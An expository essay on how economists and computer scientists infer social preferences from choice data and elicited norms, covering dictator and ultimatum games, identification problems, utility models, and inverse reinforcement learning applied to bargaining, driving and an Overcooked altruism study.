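# Inferring social preferences from choices and from elicited norms

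## Social preferences, social norms and the problem of identification

Social preferences are people's concerns for the payoffs of others as well as their own. Economists describe them with social preference parameters, which are numbers in a person's utility function that measure how much she cares about others' payoffs, inequality or norms. Researchers cannot observe these numbers directly, so they infer them, usually from choice data, which record what people did and the options they had, but not their reasons or beliefs. Researchers in a second tradition, which grew out of the theory of social norms, ask people what they expect others to do and what they think others approve of.

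Suppose a woman in an experiment receives $10 and may pass any part of it to a stranger, who has no say. She gives $5. She may have done so because she cares about the stranger's payoff, or because she dislikes having more than someone else. She may think that others expect her to split the money equally, and be willing to pay to meet that expectation. Or she may believe that most people in her place give half, and want to do the same.

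The gift is the same under all four explanations, so the difference between them doesn't matter for predicting her next gift in the same game. It starts to matter when the situation changes, and a little algebra shows why. If she gives x dollars, she keeps 10 − x. If she cares about the stranger's payoff, she might maximise ln(10 − x) + a·ln(x), where the logarithm makes each further dollar worth less than the last and a is the weight she puts on the stranger. Her best gift is then 10a/(1 + a), which is $5 when a = 1. If she dislikes being ahead, she might maximise (10 − x) − β(10 − 2x) for gifts up to $5, where β is how much she dislikes each dollar of her lead. Giving a dollar reduces her own payoff by $1 and her lead by $2, so whenever β is above 1/2 she gives until the two payoffs are equal, which again means a gift of $5.

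If the experimenter triples every dollar given, the woman who cares about the stranger's payoff still gives $5, and the stranger receives $15. The woman who dislikes inequality gives only $2.50, which leaves each of them with $7.50. Other changes to the situation distinguish between the other explanations.

| Why she gave $5 | Every gift triples | The money starts as $5 each, and she may give or take | She learns that most people gave nothing |
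|---|---|---|---|
| Care for the stranger's payoff | Gives $5 | Leaves $5 each | No change |
| Dislike of inequality | Gives $2.50 | Leaves $5 each | No change |
| Compliance with a norm | Depends on the norm for tripled gifts | Depends on the norm for taking | No change, unless she complies only when others do |
| Belief about what others do | Depends on what she expects others to give | Depends on what she expects others to do | Gives little or nothing |

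A researcher who has seen only the $5 gift can work out every row of the table but cannot tell which row the woman belongs in.

### Two games and a choice rule

Economists call the woman's situation a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with another, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled many such experiments and found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. But gifts cluster at nothing and at half, as Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) report in their review, *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*.

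In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers offer 40% on average, and most responders reject offers of 20% or less, according to the meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations*. A responder who cared only about money would instead accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest one.

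A proposer's generosity is more ambiguous than a dictator's, because a proposer may offer 40% out of fairness or out of fear that the responder will reject less. In *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, Capraro and Perc (2021) call conduct strategically unselfish when it could benefit a player financially under some beliefs about the other player, and purely unselfish when it could not under any beliefs. Capraro and colleagues note that proposers typically offer more than they believe is needed for acceptance, so fear does not seem to explain their offers fully. A responder who rejects $2 in a game played once gives up that money to leave the proposer with nothing, and she has no such strategic reason to do so.

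People facing the same options do not always choose the same way, so predicting choices from a utility function requires a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual rule is logit choice, known in machine learning as softmax or Boltzmann choice. Under this rule, the log odds of choosing one option over another are proportional to their difference in utility. The factor of proportionality, λ, measures how closely a person's choices follow her utility, and at λ = 0 she picks at random.

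Suppose a dictator can keep $10 or split it equally, and her aversion to being ahead is β = 0.6. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 to her, and splitting is worth 5. With λ = 1, the log odds of splitting are 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and she splits 73% of the time.

### What more data can fix

A researcher has to run that calculation in reverse, inferring the parameters from the choices. If a hundred dictators all have these parameters, the researcher will see roughly 73 of them split, give or take nine. With ten thousand dictators, the margin falls to about one percentage point. This is ordinary sampling error, which the researcher can reduce by spending the time or money to collect more data.

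But β = 0.55 and λ = 2 also produce exactly 73%. Splitting then yields only 0.5 more utility than keeping everything, but choices follow utility twice as closely. Adding other divisions of the $10 does not distinguish the two pairs of values either. A gift of x dollars, up to $5, yields x(2β − 1) more utility than keeping everything, so the log odds of giving are λx(2β − 1), which is the same for both pairs. Even with a million of these choices, a researcher could estimate λ(2β − 1) precisely but could not separate β from λ.

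Econometricians call two explanations observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same data. A parameter is identified when only one value of it fits unlimited data of the given kind, under the stated assumptions. This definition follows Lewbel (2018), who stresses in *The Identification Zoo* that identification logically comes before estimation, because if a parameter is not identified, no estimator will converge to its true value, however large the sample. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, apply the same requirement to whole models, calling a model identifiable if no two distinct structures within it are observationally equivalent. Manski, in *Identification and statistical decision theory*, concludes that collecting more of the same kind of data does not solve an identification problem.

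A different kind of data may distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the experimenter offers the same dictators a leaky transfer, in which they can keep $10 or give up $4, of which only $2 reaches the recipient. If β = 0.6 and λ = 1, 40% of them will give, but if β = 0.55 and λ = 2, only 20% will. One new price of giving therefore separates explanations that no number of equal-value transfers could, provided that the utility function has the right form and, more problematically, that the leak changes nothing else about how people see the choice.

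Researchers sometimes cannot estimate the parameter they want, only a combination that includes it. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages, in which people decided how much to pay into a common pool. In its model, people lose utility when they deviate from their group's norm, and the size of the loss depends on the product of two numbers. The villagers' contributions identify only the product, which the paper divides into two factors by a convention adopted for scaling. The analysis also does not separate the effects of reputation, sanctions and beliefs about others' beliefs.

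Rejections in the ultimatum game pose a similar problem. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) lists the causes to which earlier researchers have attributed them: spite, reciprocity, dislike of inequality, fairness, anger and frustration. The paper's model combines dislike of inequality with a moral concern, which is the weight a person puts on how she would fare if everyone adopted her strategy. In this model, a person must have some spite to reject a positive offer, and when spite is low, a stronger moral concern raises the lowest offer she will accept. A responder with a little spite and a strong moral concern can therefore have the same lowest acceptable offer as one with more spite and a weaker moral concern. Behavior in the dictator game helps to distinguish responders. Using estimates from another experiment, the paper predicts rejections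 both from people who would give nothing as dictators and from people who would give a substantial share.

Data can also narrow a parameter without fixing it, which econometricians call set identification. Suppose a responder loses α units of utility for every dollar she is behind the proposer. If she accepts $2 when the proposer keeps $8, her utility is 2 − 6α, and if she rejects, it is 0. Leaving aside the noise in the logit rule, a rejection therefore shows that α is above 1/3, but not how far above.

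### When the payoffs stay the same

That inference about α assumes that only the payoffs matter. In a 2003 experiment that Capraro and Perc describe, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher varied the proposer's alternative to an 8/2 division. Responders accepted the 8/2 division more often when the only alternative was for the proposer to keep all $10 than when it was an equal split. Accepting and rejecting had the same monetary consequences in both cases, so a single α, which multiplies the same $6 gap each time, cannot explain both acceptance rates.

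The alternatives open to the proposer are part of the context of the choice. Context means everything about a choice situation other than the final payoffs, including the wording, who owns the money first, who is watching, and which actions lead to which payoffs. Two situations are payoff-equivalent when they offer the same final payoffs but differ in context. The give-or-take game in the table above is payoff-equivalent to the standard dictator game, so a utility function defined on payoffs alone must predict the same divisions in both.

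The evidence is mixed on whether people behave the same in both versions. Krupka and Weber (2013) ran both and found sizeable differences in behaviour. Capraro and colleagues count that experiment among those in which dictators were more generous when the money did not start out as theirs, but they also list four others that failed to reproduce the effect. The evidence is firmer that dictators give less when they also have the option to take. In an experiment by List (2007), the dictator had $10 and the recipient $5, and about 70% of dictators gave something. When other dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, only 20% took it, but the most common gift fell from $2.50 to nothing. Engel's meta-analysis had found no significant effect of such an option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reworked it and found that taking options reduce giving.

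Ownership can matter even when the instructions stay the same. An equal split is the usual norm in the dictator game, as *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) recounts, but dictators who had to work for the money may feel that the recipient deserves less of it. If context changes behavior by changing what people think the situation calls for, a researcher needs to know what they think, which can mean at least three different things.

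### Three kinds of belief

An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in one's group do in a situation. A normative expectation is a belief about what others in one's group think one ought to do. A personal normative belief is what a person herself thinks one ought to do. These terms come from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In her theory, people follow a social norm on condition that they hold the right empirical and normative expectations. Economists and psychologists often use the roughly corresponding terms descriptive, injunctive and personal norms.

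Our dictator could believe that most people keep the whole $10, that most people nevertheless think people should share it, and that she herself owes a stranger nothing.

Such combinations are common outside the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which every landlord said he would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A signed lease would show that a landlord rented to such a couple, but not what he believed about other landlords.

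When people act on a belief that the records omit, the omission affects what can be inferred from their behaviour. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, give the example of women doing less paid work than men. A norm against mothers working long hours would produce this pattern, but so would lower wages for women or a higher value that women place on time at home. Data on hours alone cannot distinguish between these causes, which may also reinforce one another, for instance if employers discriminate more where the norm is stronger.

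Their most telling example comes from Saudi Arabia, where women typically needed a husband's or father's permission to work outside the home. Bursztyn and colleagues asked young husbands for their own views on this and for their guesses about other men's views. Nearly 90% considered it appropriate for women to work outside the home, and a large majority underestimated how many other men agreed. Few women worked, and an economist who knew only that could have explained it by assuming that husbands strongly disliked having working wives. The researchers then corrected the beliefs of some husbands, chosen at random. Those husbands became more willing to help their wives look for work, and four months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. The random correction showed that the mistaken beliefs affected behavior, whereas a survey alone would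 have shown only that husbands held them.

Different beliefs may well drive conduct in different cases. In a 2009 experiment, Bicchieri and Xiao told some dictators what earlier players had done and told others what earlier players thought one ought to do. Either message changed how much dictators gave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when dictators heard both messages and the two conflicted, only the one about what others had done had an effect. Capraro and Perc, however, think that conduct in anonymous games depends mostly on personal normative beliefs. They point to an experiment in which dictators who heard outsiders' advice on what to give became more generous only when their choices were public.

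### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how much they need to measure besides choices. Some hold that an economist can estimate the parameters from choices alone if the options vary enough. Computer scientists take a similar approach with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's reward function from its observed sequence of actions. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and researchers assume that the agent maximises this reward over time. Others hold that researchers must ask people about norms, because situations with the same payoffs can call for different conduct, and choices in one situation do not reveal the norm in another. Some take a middle position, using choices as the main evidence but also measuring beliefs, so that they do not mistake people's expectations for their preferences. Others think that an observer can learn the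 norms without asking anyone, by watching what people do and what they punish in others.

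## The case for inferring preferences from choices

Economists who rely on choices alone do so partly because anyone can tell an interviewer that she cares about strangers, even if she would give up nothing for them. Someone who gives up $5 of her own money shows that giving was worth at least $5 to her, whatever her reason. People may also be unable to state the numbers a researcher needs. Few could say how many cents they would pay to raise a stranger's income by a dollar, but almost anyone can choose between two divisions of money on a screen.

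The greater attraction is that a few stable numbers might explain behavior in many situations and predict it in ones that have never occurred. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danes wanted from a car and used the estimates to compute the effects of tax rates never tried there. An economist who knew how much weight people put on others' payoffs could hope to do the same for a new bargaining rule or a new way of raising money for charity.

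### Two utility functions

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) made the best-known attempt to explain many games with the same few numbers. In their model, a person who receives x while another receives y has the utility

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

The formula combines the dislike of being behind, α, and the dislike of being ahead, β, from the earlier examples. Fehr and Schmidt assume α is at least as large as β, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also assume β is at least 0 and below 1, because a person with β above 1 would throw away her own money to shrink her lead.

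With these two numbers, Fehr and Schmidt could explain fair conduct in one institution and harsh conduct in another without changing anyone's preferences. An ultimatum responder who accepts a share s below one half gains s but falls behind the proposer by 1 − 2s, so she rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). With α = 1/2 she rejects anything under a quarter, and even a selfish proposer who knows this will offer a quarter. Suppose instead that several proposers compete and the responder accepts only the best offer. A proposer who dislikes being behind would rather not give nearly everything away, but if she offers less, a rival wins and she ends up behind with nothing. So she outbids the others, just as a selfish proposer would.

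Charness and Rabin (2002) wrote utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U = (1 − w)·x + w·y.

The weight w on the other's payoff equals ρ when the person is ahead and σ when she is behind, and it falls by θ if the other person has behaved badly. With two people and no θ, this is the Fehr–Schmidt function in different notation. When she is ahead, Fehr and Schmidt's formula rearranges to (1 − β)x + βy, so ρ = β. When she is behind, it becomes (1 + α)x − αy, so σ = −α.

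The two models differ in the sign they allow for σ. Fehr and Schmidt do not let α be negative, so in their model nobody who is behind would pay to help the person ahead of her. Charness and Rabin allow σ to be positive, as it would be for someone who wants to raise the total payoff even when others get most of it. A researcher can find out which is right by letting people who are behind raise the other person's payoff at a low price.

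The weights determine how much a person will pay to add one dollar to the other's payoff. Giving up c dollars to do so lowers her utility by (1 − w)c and raises it by w, so she will pay up to w/(1 − w) dollars. With w = 0.25, she will pay up to 33 cents.

### Do givers contradict themselves?

Both formulas assume that a giver ranks pairs of payoffs consistently. Andreoni and Miller tested this in *Giving according to GARP* (2002), where GARP stands for the generalized axiom of revealed preference. They gave each dictator several budgets with different prices of giving and checked whether the dictator's choices contradicted one another.

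A dictator's choices can contradict each other. In one budget, she has $10, and each dollar she gives adds $1 to the recipient's payoff. She keeps $4 and gives $6. Later she has only $6, but each dollar she gives adds $3. She keeps $5 and gives $1, so the recipient gets $3. In the first budget, she could have had $5 for herself and $3 for the recipient, with $2 left over, so her choice shows that she prefers the 4/6 division to the 5/3 division. In the second, she could have had the 4/6 division by giving $2, but she chose 5/3. No utility function that increases with both payoffs can explain both choices.

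Nearly all of Andreoni and Miller's subjects avoided such contradictions or came very close. This supports treating generosity like a taste for any other good, which people buy less of when its price goes up. But selfish people pass the test easily, since someone who always keeps everything cannot contradict herself. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) reports that Andreoni and Miller classed 47% of their subjects as selfish. Passing the test also doesn't show how much weight a person puts on others, so researchers have to estimate it.

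### From menus to parameters

Bruhin and colleagues estimated these weights for university students in Zurich. Each student chose 117 times between two ways to divide money with an anonymous partner, and the researchers paid out three of these choices, picked at random. In 39 of the choices, the student acted as a dictator. She got less than her partner under both options in 13 of these, more under both in another 13, and more under only one in the rest. Within each set, the researchers varied how much she had to give up to change her partner's payoff by one point.

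A simplified example shows how to infer the weight ρ from such menus. A woman has $12 and her partner has $4. In menu A she can give up $1 to add $5 to her partner's payoff, and in menu B she can give up $1 to add $2. She gives up the dollar in menu A, at a price of 20 cents per dollar added, but keeps it in menu B, where the price is 50 cents. If she never made mistakes, her ρ would have to lie between 1/6 and 1/3.

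To allow for mistakes, the researcher applies the logit choice rule. The log odds of giving are λ(6ρ − 1) in menu A and λ(3ρ − 1) in menu B. The researcher then asks how likely the two observed choices would be for different values of ρ. With λ = 2, the answers are:

| Candidate value of ρ | Chance of giving in A | Chance of refusing in B | Likelihood of both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% | 0.10 |
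| 0.25 | 73% | 62% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 27% | 0.26 |

Of these three values, 0.25 fits best. In practice, a computer multiplies the probabilities of all the choices and finds the values of ρ, σ and λ that maximize the product. It can estimate the weights ρ and σ separately from λ because the price of giving varies.

The other 78 choices measured reciprocity by repeating the dictator menus after the partner had made a move. In one example, the partner could have taken 530 points and left the student with 550. Instead, the partner let the student choose between 1,050 for herself with 270 for the partner, and 690 for herself with 390 for the partner. Both options gave the student more, and the partner less, than the partner could have taken at the start. If students chose the second option more often than in the same menu without the earlier move, the researchers attributed the difference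 to reciprocity. In half of these games, the partner's move hurt the student instead. Choices could not show whether students saw the moves as kind or unkind, so Bruhin and colleagues asked them to rate 18 of the moves, and the ratings matched what the researchers had intended.

An economist also has to decide how many sets of parameters to estimate. A single set fitted to all the students in Bruhin and colleagues' data implies that the average student would pay 33 cents to add a dollar to her partner's payoff when ahead and about 10 cents when behind. Such a student would reduce her partner's payoff only by mistake, yet in some menus up to 20% of students reduced it. Separate estimates for each student capture such differences but also pick up much of the noise in her choices.

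Bruhin and colleagues preferred to divide the students into a few types. They fixed the number of types in advance and estimated each type's weights and its share of the students. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each student belonged to each type. Three types produced the clearest classification. With two or four, the estimates changed significantly when the same students returned three months later.

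| Type | Share of students | Would pay to give $1 when ahead | Would pay to give $1 when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Behindness-averse | About 10% | Nothing significant | Nothing, and would pay to reduce the other's payoff |

Bruhin and colleagues estimate that behindness-averse people would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from another person. That amount implies a weight σ of about −3.5 under the paper's formula, but the menus can only measure weights down to −3, so the true amount is probably lower.

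No selfish type appeared, although simulations indicated that the method would have found one if there had been one. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that moderate altruists looked selfish in earlier experiments because helping others cost too much. About nine in ten students put positive weight on the other person's payoff even when they were behind, which Charness and Rabin's model allows but Fehr and Schmidt's does not. But this may be peculiar to students. Bruhin and colleagues cite Kerschbamer and Müller, who found that roughly two thirds of 3,500 people in a German panel disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind.

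The types were fairly stable. Of the 160 students whose choices were consistent enough to analyse, 76% belonged to the same type three months later. The behindness-averse type was the exception, because only 56.5% of the students in it in the second session had also been in it in the first.

Bruhin and colleagues then tested the most important claim, that the parameters predict behavior in other games. In ten trust games, a partner could either take 600 points for each player or trust the student. If the partner trusted her, the student could keep 1,200 points and leave the partner nothing, or give up some points so that the partner got 900. The cost to the student ranged from 0 to 900 points across the games. A moderate altruist who pays at most 15 cents to give someone a dollar would give up to about 135 points for the partner to get 900. If she makes no mistakes, she should repay trust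 when it costs 0 or 100 points, but not when it costs 200 or more.

Demographic and psychological variables explained only 5.9% of the variance in whether students repaid trust. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 34.9%, and adding predictions based on each student's own estimates raised it only to 37.4%. The 12 preference parameters for the types therefore predicted almost as well as the 640 for individual students. But moderate altruists repaid trust more often than predicted, and so did the behindness-averse, whose estimated preferences implied that they would repay it only by mistake.

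Economists in this tradition can respond to such failures by adding the missing factors to the model. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews evidence on how merit and luck affect people's distributional preferences, and on guilt and concern for one's image. Each can enter the utility function with its own parameter. Each addition improves the fit but makes it harder to claim that a few parameters explain behavior in many situations.

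### The same inference for sequences of actions

Each of the students' choices had immediate payoffs, but a driver or a cook takes many actions in a row, and each one changes what she can do next. Computer scientists developed IRL for such cases. They model the situation as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and how much later rewards count. Researchers usually know these or estimate them from data, but they don't know the reward function.

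The simplest approach is to make the reward linear in features:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a).

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each feature φ is something the researcher can measure, such as whether the cook has just delivered a soup or passed an onion to her neighbour. Each weight w is how much the cook values the corresponding feature. A weight on the neighbour's gain has the same role as ρ or σ.

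Ng and Russell (2000), who introduced IRL, looked for reward functions that would make the observed behavior optimal. Many do, including one that assigns zero to everything and so makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore favored reward functions under which departing from the observed behavior would lose the most reward. This approach suits an agent who always acts optimally, but people make mistakes.

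Ziebart and colleagues (2008) allowed for them with maximum-entropy IRL. They assigned probabilities to paths, meaning sequences of states and actions, so that the average features matched those of the observed behavior. Among the distributions that did this, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as those averages permit. In its simplest form, this makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

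Suppose a cook has time either to make two soups or to make one soup and pass three onions to her neighbour. A soup is worth 1 and a passed onion is worth w, so the two options are worth 2 and 1 + 3w, and the log odds of sharing are 3w − 1. If 40% of cooks share, the log odds are about −0.41, and w is about 0.2. A computer finds this value by trial and error. It simulates cooks with a trial value of w, counts the onions they pass, and raises w if real cooks pass more.

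Economists had arrived at almost the same formula independently. Rawat and Rust show that both fields make the probability of an action proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. If nothing follows, Q is just the immediate reward, and the formula becomes the logit rule that Bruhin and colleagues applied to their menus. Economists attribute the randomness to influences that the person observes and the researcher does not, whereas computer scientists model it as a preference for varying one's actions.

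IRL lets researchers study behavior that they could never present as a series of menus. Rawat and Rust describe how Google estimated a 360-million-parameter model from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. For social preferences, however, the choice of features is critical. If a motive is missing from the list, IRL cannot give it a weight and may attribute its effects to features that tend to accompany it.

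### Bargainers, drivers and cooks

In *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Nouri, Georgila and Traum used IRL to study why people in different countries play the ultimatum game differently. Because they had no records of individual players, they simulated players in a five-round game over $100, using published distributions of offers and acceptances from experiments in the United States, Japan, Israel and the former Yugoslavia. The published figures covered only the first and last rounds, so they interpolated the three in between.

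Nouri and colleagues then inferred reward functions from the simulated play. The functions' features included a player's own gain, the other player's gain, the ratio between them, and the smaller of the two. They measured fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For Japanese proposers, the divergence was 0.74 with the inferred reward, 4.86 with a reward for wealth alone, and 4.01 with a random reward. The inferred reward also fitted best for proposers and responders in the other three countries. A reward inferred from one country usually fitted that country better than rewards from the others did, but the Israeli reward fitted American and Japanese responders as well as their own countries' rewards did. The researchers concluded that cultures differ in their goals, not only in their conventions.

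The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Nouri and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that people everywhere want the same things but expect different behavior from others. In the wealth-only model, proposers could learn to raise their offers to avoid rejection, but they were trained against responders who accepted offers at the published rates. The model did not allow for proposers who misjudged those rates, and the researchers had no data on what proposers believed.

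The inferred reward was also very flexible. The researchers listed 33 features and paired each with the 11 possible offers, which gave the proposer's reward more than 360 weights. One feature, that the proposer gains at least $0, is always true. When it is paired with an offer of $40, its weight is a bonus for offering $40. A reward with such bonuses can reproduce a country's usual offers without revealing why people make them.

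The drivers in a 2019 application faced real costs and real danger. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, wanted self-driving cars to predict whether a human driver would let them in. They described each driver by her social value orientation, an angle φ that sets the weights on her own reward and another driver's:

U = cos(φ)·(own reward) + sin(φ)·(other's reward).

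A driver with an angle of 0° cares only about her own reward, one at 45° values both drivers' rewards equally, and one at −45° wants to beat the other driver. Someone who would pay 33 cents to give another person a dollar has an angle of about 18°.

Schwarting and colleagues used IRL to learn drivers' rewards from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. The rewards could depend on things like delay, comfort and the distance between cars. For each candidate angle, they predicted how a driver would move if all the drivers responded optimally to one another, and judged the angle by how closely the prediction matched the driver's actual movements. They tested the predictions on 92 merges, using as a baseline a model in which each driver treats other cars as moving obstacles. Assuming that drivers respond to one another but are selfish reduced the squared error in predicted positions by about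 5% from this baseline. Giving each driver the best constant angle reduced it by 18% from the baseline, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%.

The angle helps to predict driving, but it may not measure how much drivers care about each other. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, a driver appeared selfish when she left no gap, more prosocial a few seconds later when she dropped back, and selfish again once the other car had merged. Her concern for the other driver could hardly have risen and fallen so quickly. She may have dropped back because she now expected the other car to cut in, feared a collision, or thought it was the other car's turn. Schwarting and colleagues did not test these explanations. They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, but a driver whose lane is about to end has to push in,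 however much she cares about others.

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used IRL to compare altruism in 190 white and 110 Latino adults living in the US. Each participant played a version of the video game Overcooked, with a minute to cook and deliver as many onion soups as she could. Across the kitchen, another cook had to walk further for onions and called for help. The participant could pass this cook onions, but that left less time for her own soups. She did not know that the other cook was a computer program. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and white participants shared 0.14.

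The researchers trained an AI agent on each group's play in that round, using 2,958 occasions on which a participant picked up an onion and either cooked it or gave it away. They used maximum-entropy IRL with a small neural network instead of a linear reward. If having the resource oneself is worth 1, the inferred value of the other player having it was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the white group. The Latino group's inferred value was more than three times the white group's, although it had shared 1.7 times as much per soup.

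Oliveira and colleagues also tested the agents in a new scenario, in which each agent had an income and could donate some of its money to a poorer one. They matched onions in the game to money in the new scenario by hand, and carried the weights over. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more, as one would expect from its larger weight on the other's resources. Nobody has checked whether people in the two groups would donate in the same pattern. The researchers suggest doing so, and say a mismatch would mean the agents had not learned the groups' values. In the University of Washington's account of the study, senior author Rajesh Rao suggests that companies could eventually use such a method to teach an AI system a culture's values before deploying it there.

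The weights were inferred from choices that involved less sacrifice than the argument for this approach requires. Participants received $2 however many soups they delivered, so sharing an onion took time and lost them points but did not reduce their pay. The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the white participants and 52% of the Latino ones. Men shared more than women, and this difference was about twice as large as the overall difference between the groups. The difference in sharing between the groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But they trained the agents on each group's play without these adjustments, so gender may account for part of the gap between the weights.

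In the second round, participants worked on the harder side of the kitchen, and a random half of them received onions from the other cook. Those who had received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. The participants who received help may have become more altruistic, or wanted to return a favor, or learned that players of this game help each other. Oliveira and colleagues cannot tell which, because they did not ask participants what they believed about the other player.

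## What choices leave undetermined

Oliveira and colleagues could not have learned from more rounds of Overcooked why the participants who had received help later shared more. Economists and computer scientists have worked out what choice data leave undetermined, and when choices in a second environment can determine it.

### One pattern of behavior, many rewards

Rawat and Rust trace the problem to the logit rule. With λ = 1, the log odds of choosing action a over action b in state s equal Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including what follows from it. Choices therefore reveal only how much more valuable one action is than another in the same state. Adding 5 to the value of every action in a state would not change the probability of choosing any of them.

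Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many values of the reward function choices leave undetermined. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the researcher observes only 2 independent ones per state, or 20 in all, and 10 numbers remain free. This count assumes that she already knows how patient people are and what they expect each action to lead to. If she has to infer those as well, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 321 unknowns for the same 20 observations. Rawat and Rust's survey describes this as having "more equations than unknowns", but there are more unknowns than equations.

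The rewards that fit the same behavior have a simple formula. Let δ be the discount factor, which measures how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and let J(s) be the value of being in state s. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ·E[J(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that action a may lead to. Now pick any number h(s) for each state and subtract it from the value of every action there. Choices stay the same, and the value of being in the state also falls by h(s). To find the reward that produces these new values, subtract the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action:

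r′(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − h(s)] − δ·E[J(s′) − h(s′)] = r(s, a) + δ·E[h(s′)] − h(s).

The reward function predicts the same choices whatever numbers the researcher picks for h. No reward function outside this family predicts those choices, because they determine the differences between actions in each state, and only adding the same amount to every action in a state keeps those differences unchanged.

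Suppose helping a colleague takes a woman 1 unit of effort, and everyone in the office sees whether she helps. She may be an altruist who values the colleague's gain at 2, so that helping is worth 1 to her overall. Or she may care nothing for the colleague but value her reputation. Helping gives her good standing afterwards, which she values at 2, so she loses 1 now and gains 2 later. Ignoring discounting, helping is again worth 1. Either way, she helps 73% of the time. The two reward functions belong to the same family, because setting h to −2 in the state of good standing and to 0 everywhere else turns the altruist's into the reputation-seeker's.

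If she can help in secret, the altruist still helps 73% of the time. The reputation-seeker does so only 27% of the time, because secret help doesn't improve anyone's standing and she would lose 1 by helping. The two agents differ because the term δ·E[h(s′)] in the formula, an average over the next states in the original environment, lowers the reward for helping by 2. That reduction remains when helping no longer leads to good standing, but the 2 units that offset it are gone.

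Cao and colleagues relate this to a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who showed that such adjustments do not change the best behavior in any environment if they depend on the state a person actually reaches. If people could no longer gain good standing, a penalty of 2 for entering it would no longer apply, but a penalty for helping still would.

The easiest reward in the family to compute is the logarithm of the choice probability. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward always fits perfectly. Using it also means assuming that people care only about the present, so it predicts that they will act as before no matter how much the consequences of their actions change. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods tacitly make the same assumption.

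Researchers can still make some predictions without knowing whether the woman is an altruist or a reputation-seeker. If the employer pays her half a unit each time she helps in public, the log odds of helping rise from 1 to 1.5 in either case, and she helps 82% of the time. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), among others, for the general result that researchers can predict the effects of some changes without knowing the true reward.

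### Anchors and second environments

Economists often pick one member of the family by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, such as that doing nothing is always worth 0. In the office, this excludes the reputation-seeker's reward, because good standing is worth 2 to her even if she does nothing more. But if the woman is a reputation-seeker, the estimates will fit her public behavior perfectly and get her private behavior wrong. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

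The assumption that opting out yields nothing is more credible in some settings than in others. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments and could stop at any time. The researchers assumed that a reader who stopped got nothing further from the story, which seems reasonable. In social situations, opting out usually has consequences, because someone who refuses to help may lose the good opinion of others.

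A researcher can avoid the assumption if she observes people with the same reward in two different environments. A wrong reward then goes undetected only if it fits the behavior in both. This means that there must be numbers h(s) for the first environment and k(s) for the second such that

h(s) − δ·E₁[h(s′)] = k(s) − δ·E₂[k(s′)]

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next states in the two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that if this equation holds only when h or k is the same in all states, the choices determine the reward up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter, since adding the same amount to every reward never changes a choice. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 equations for 20 unknowns, so the condition will usually hold as long as actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. The theorem also covers people who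 share a reward but differ in patience.

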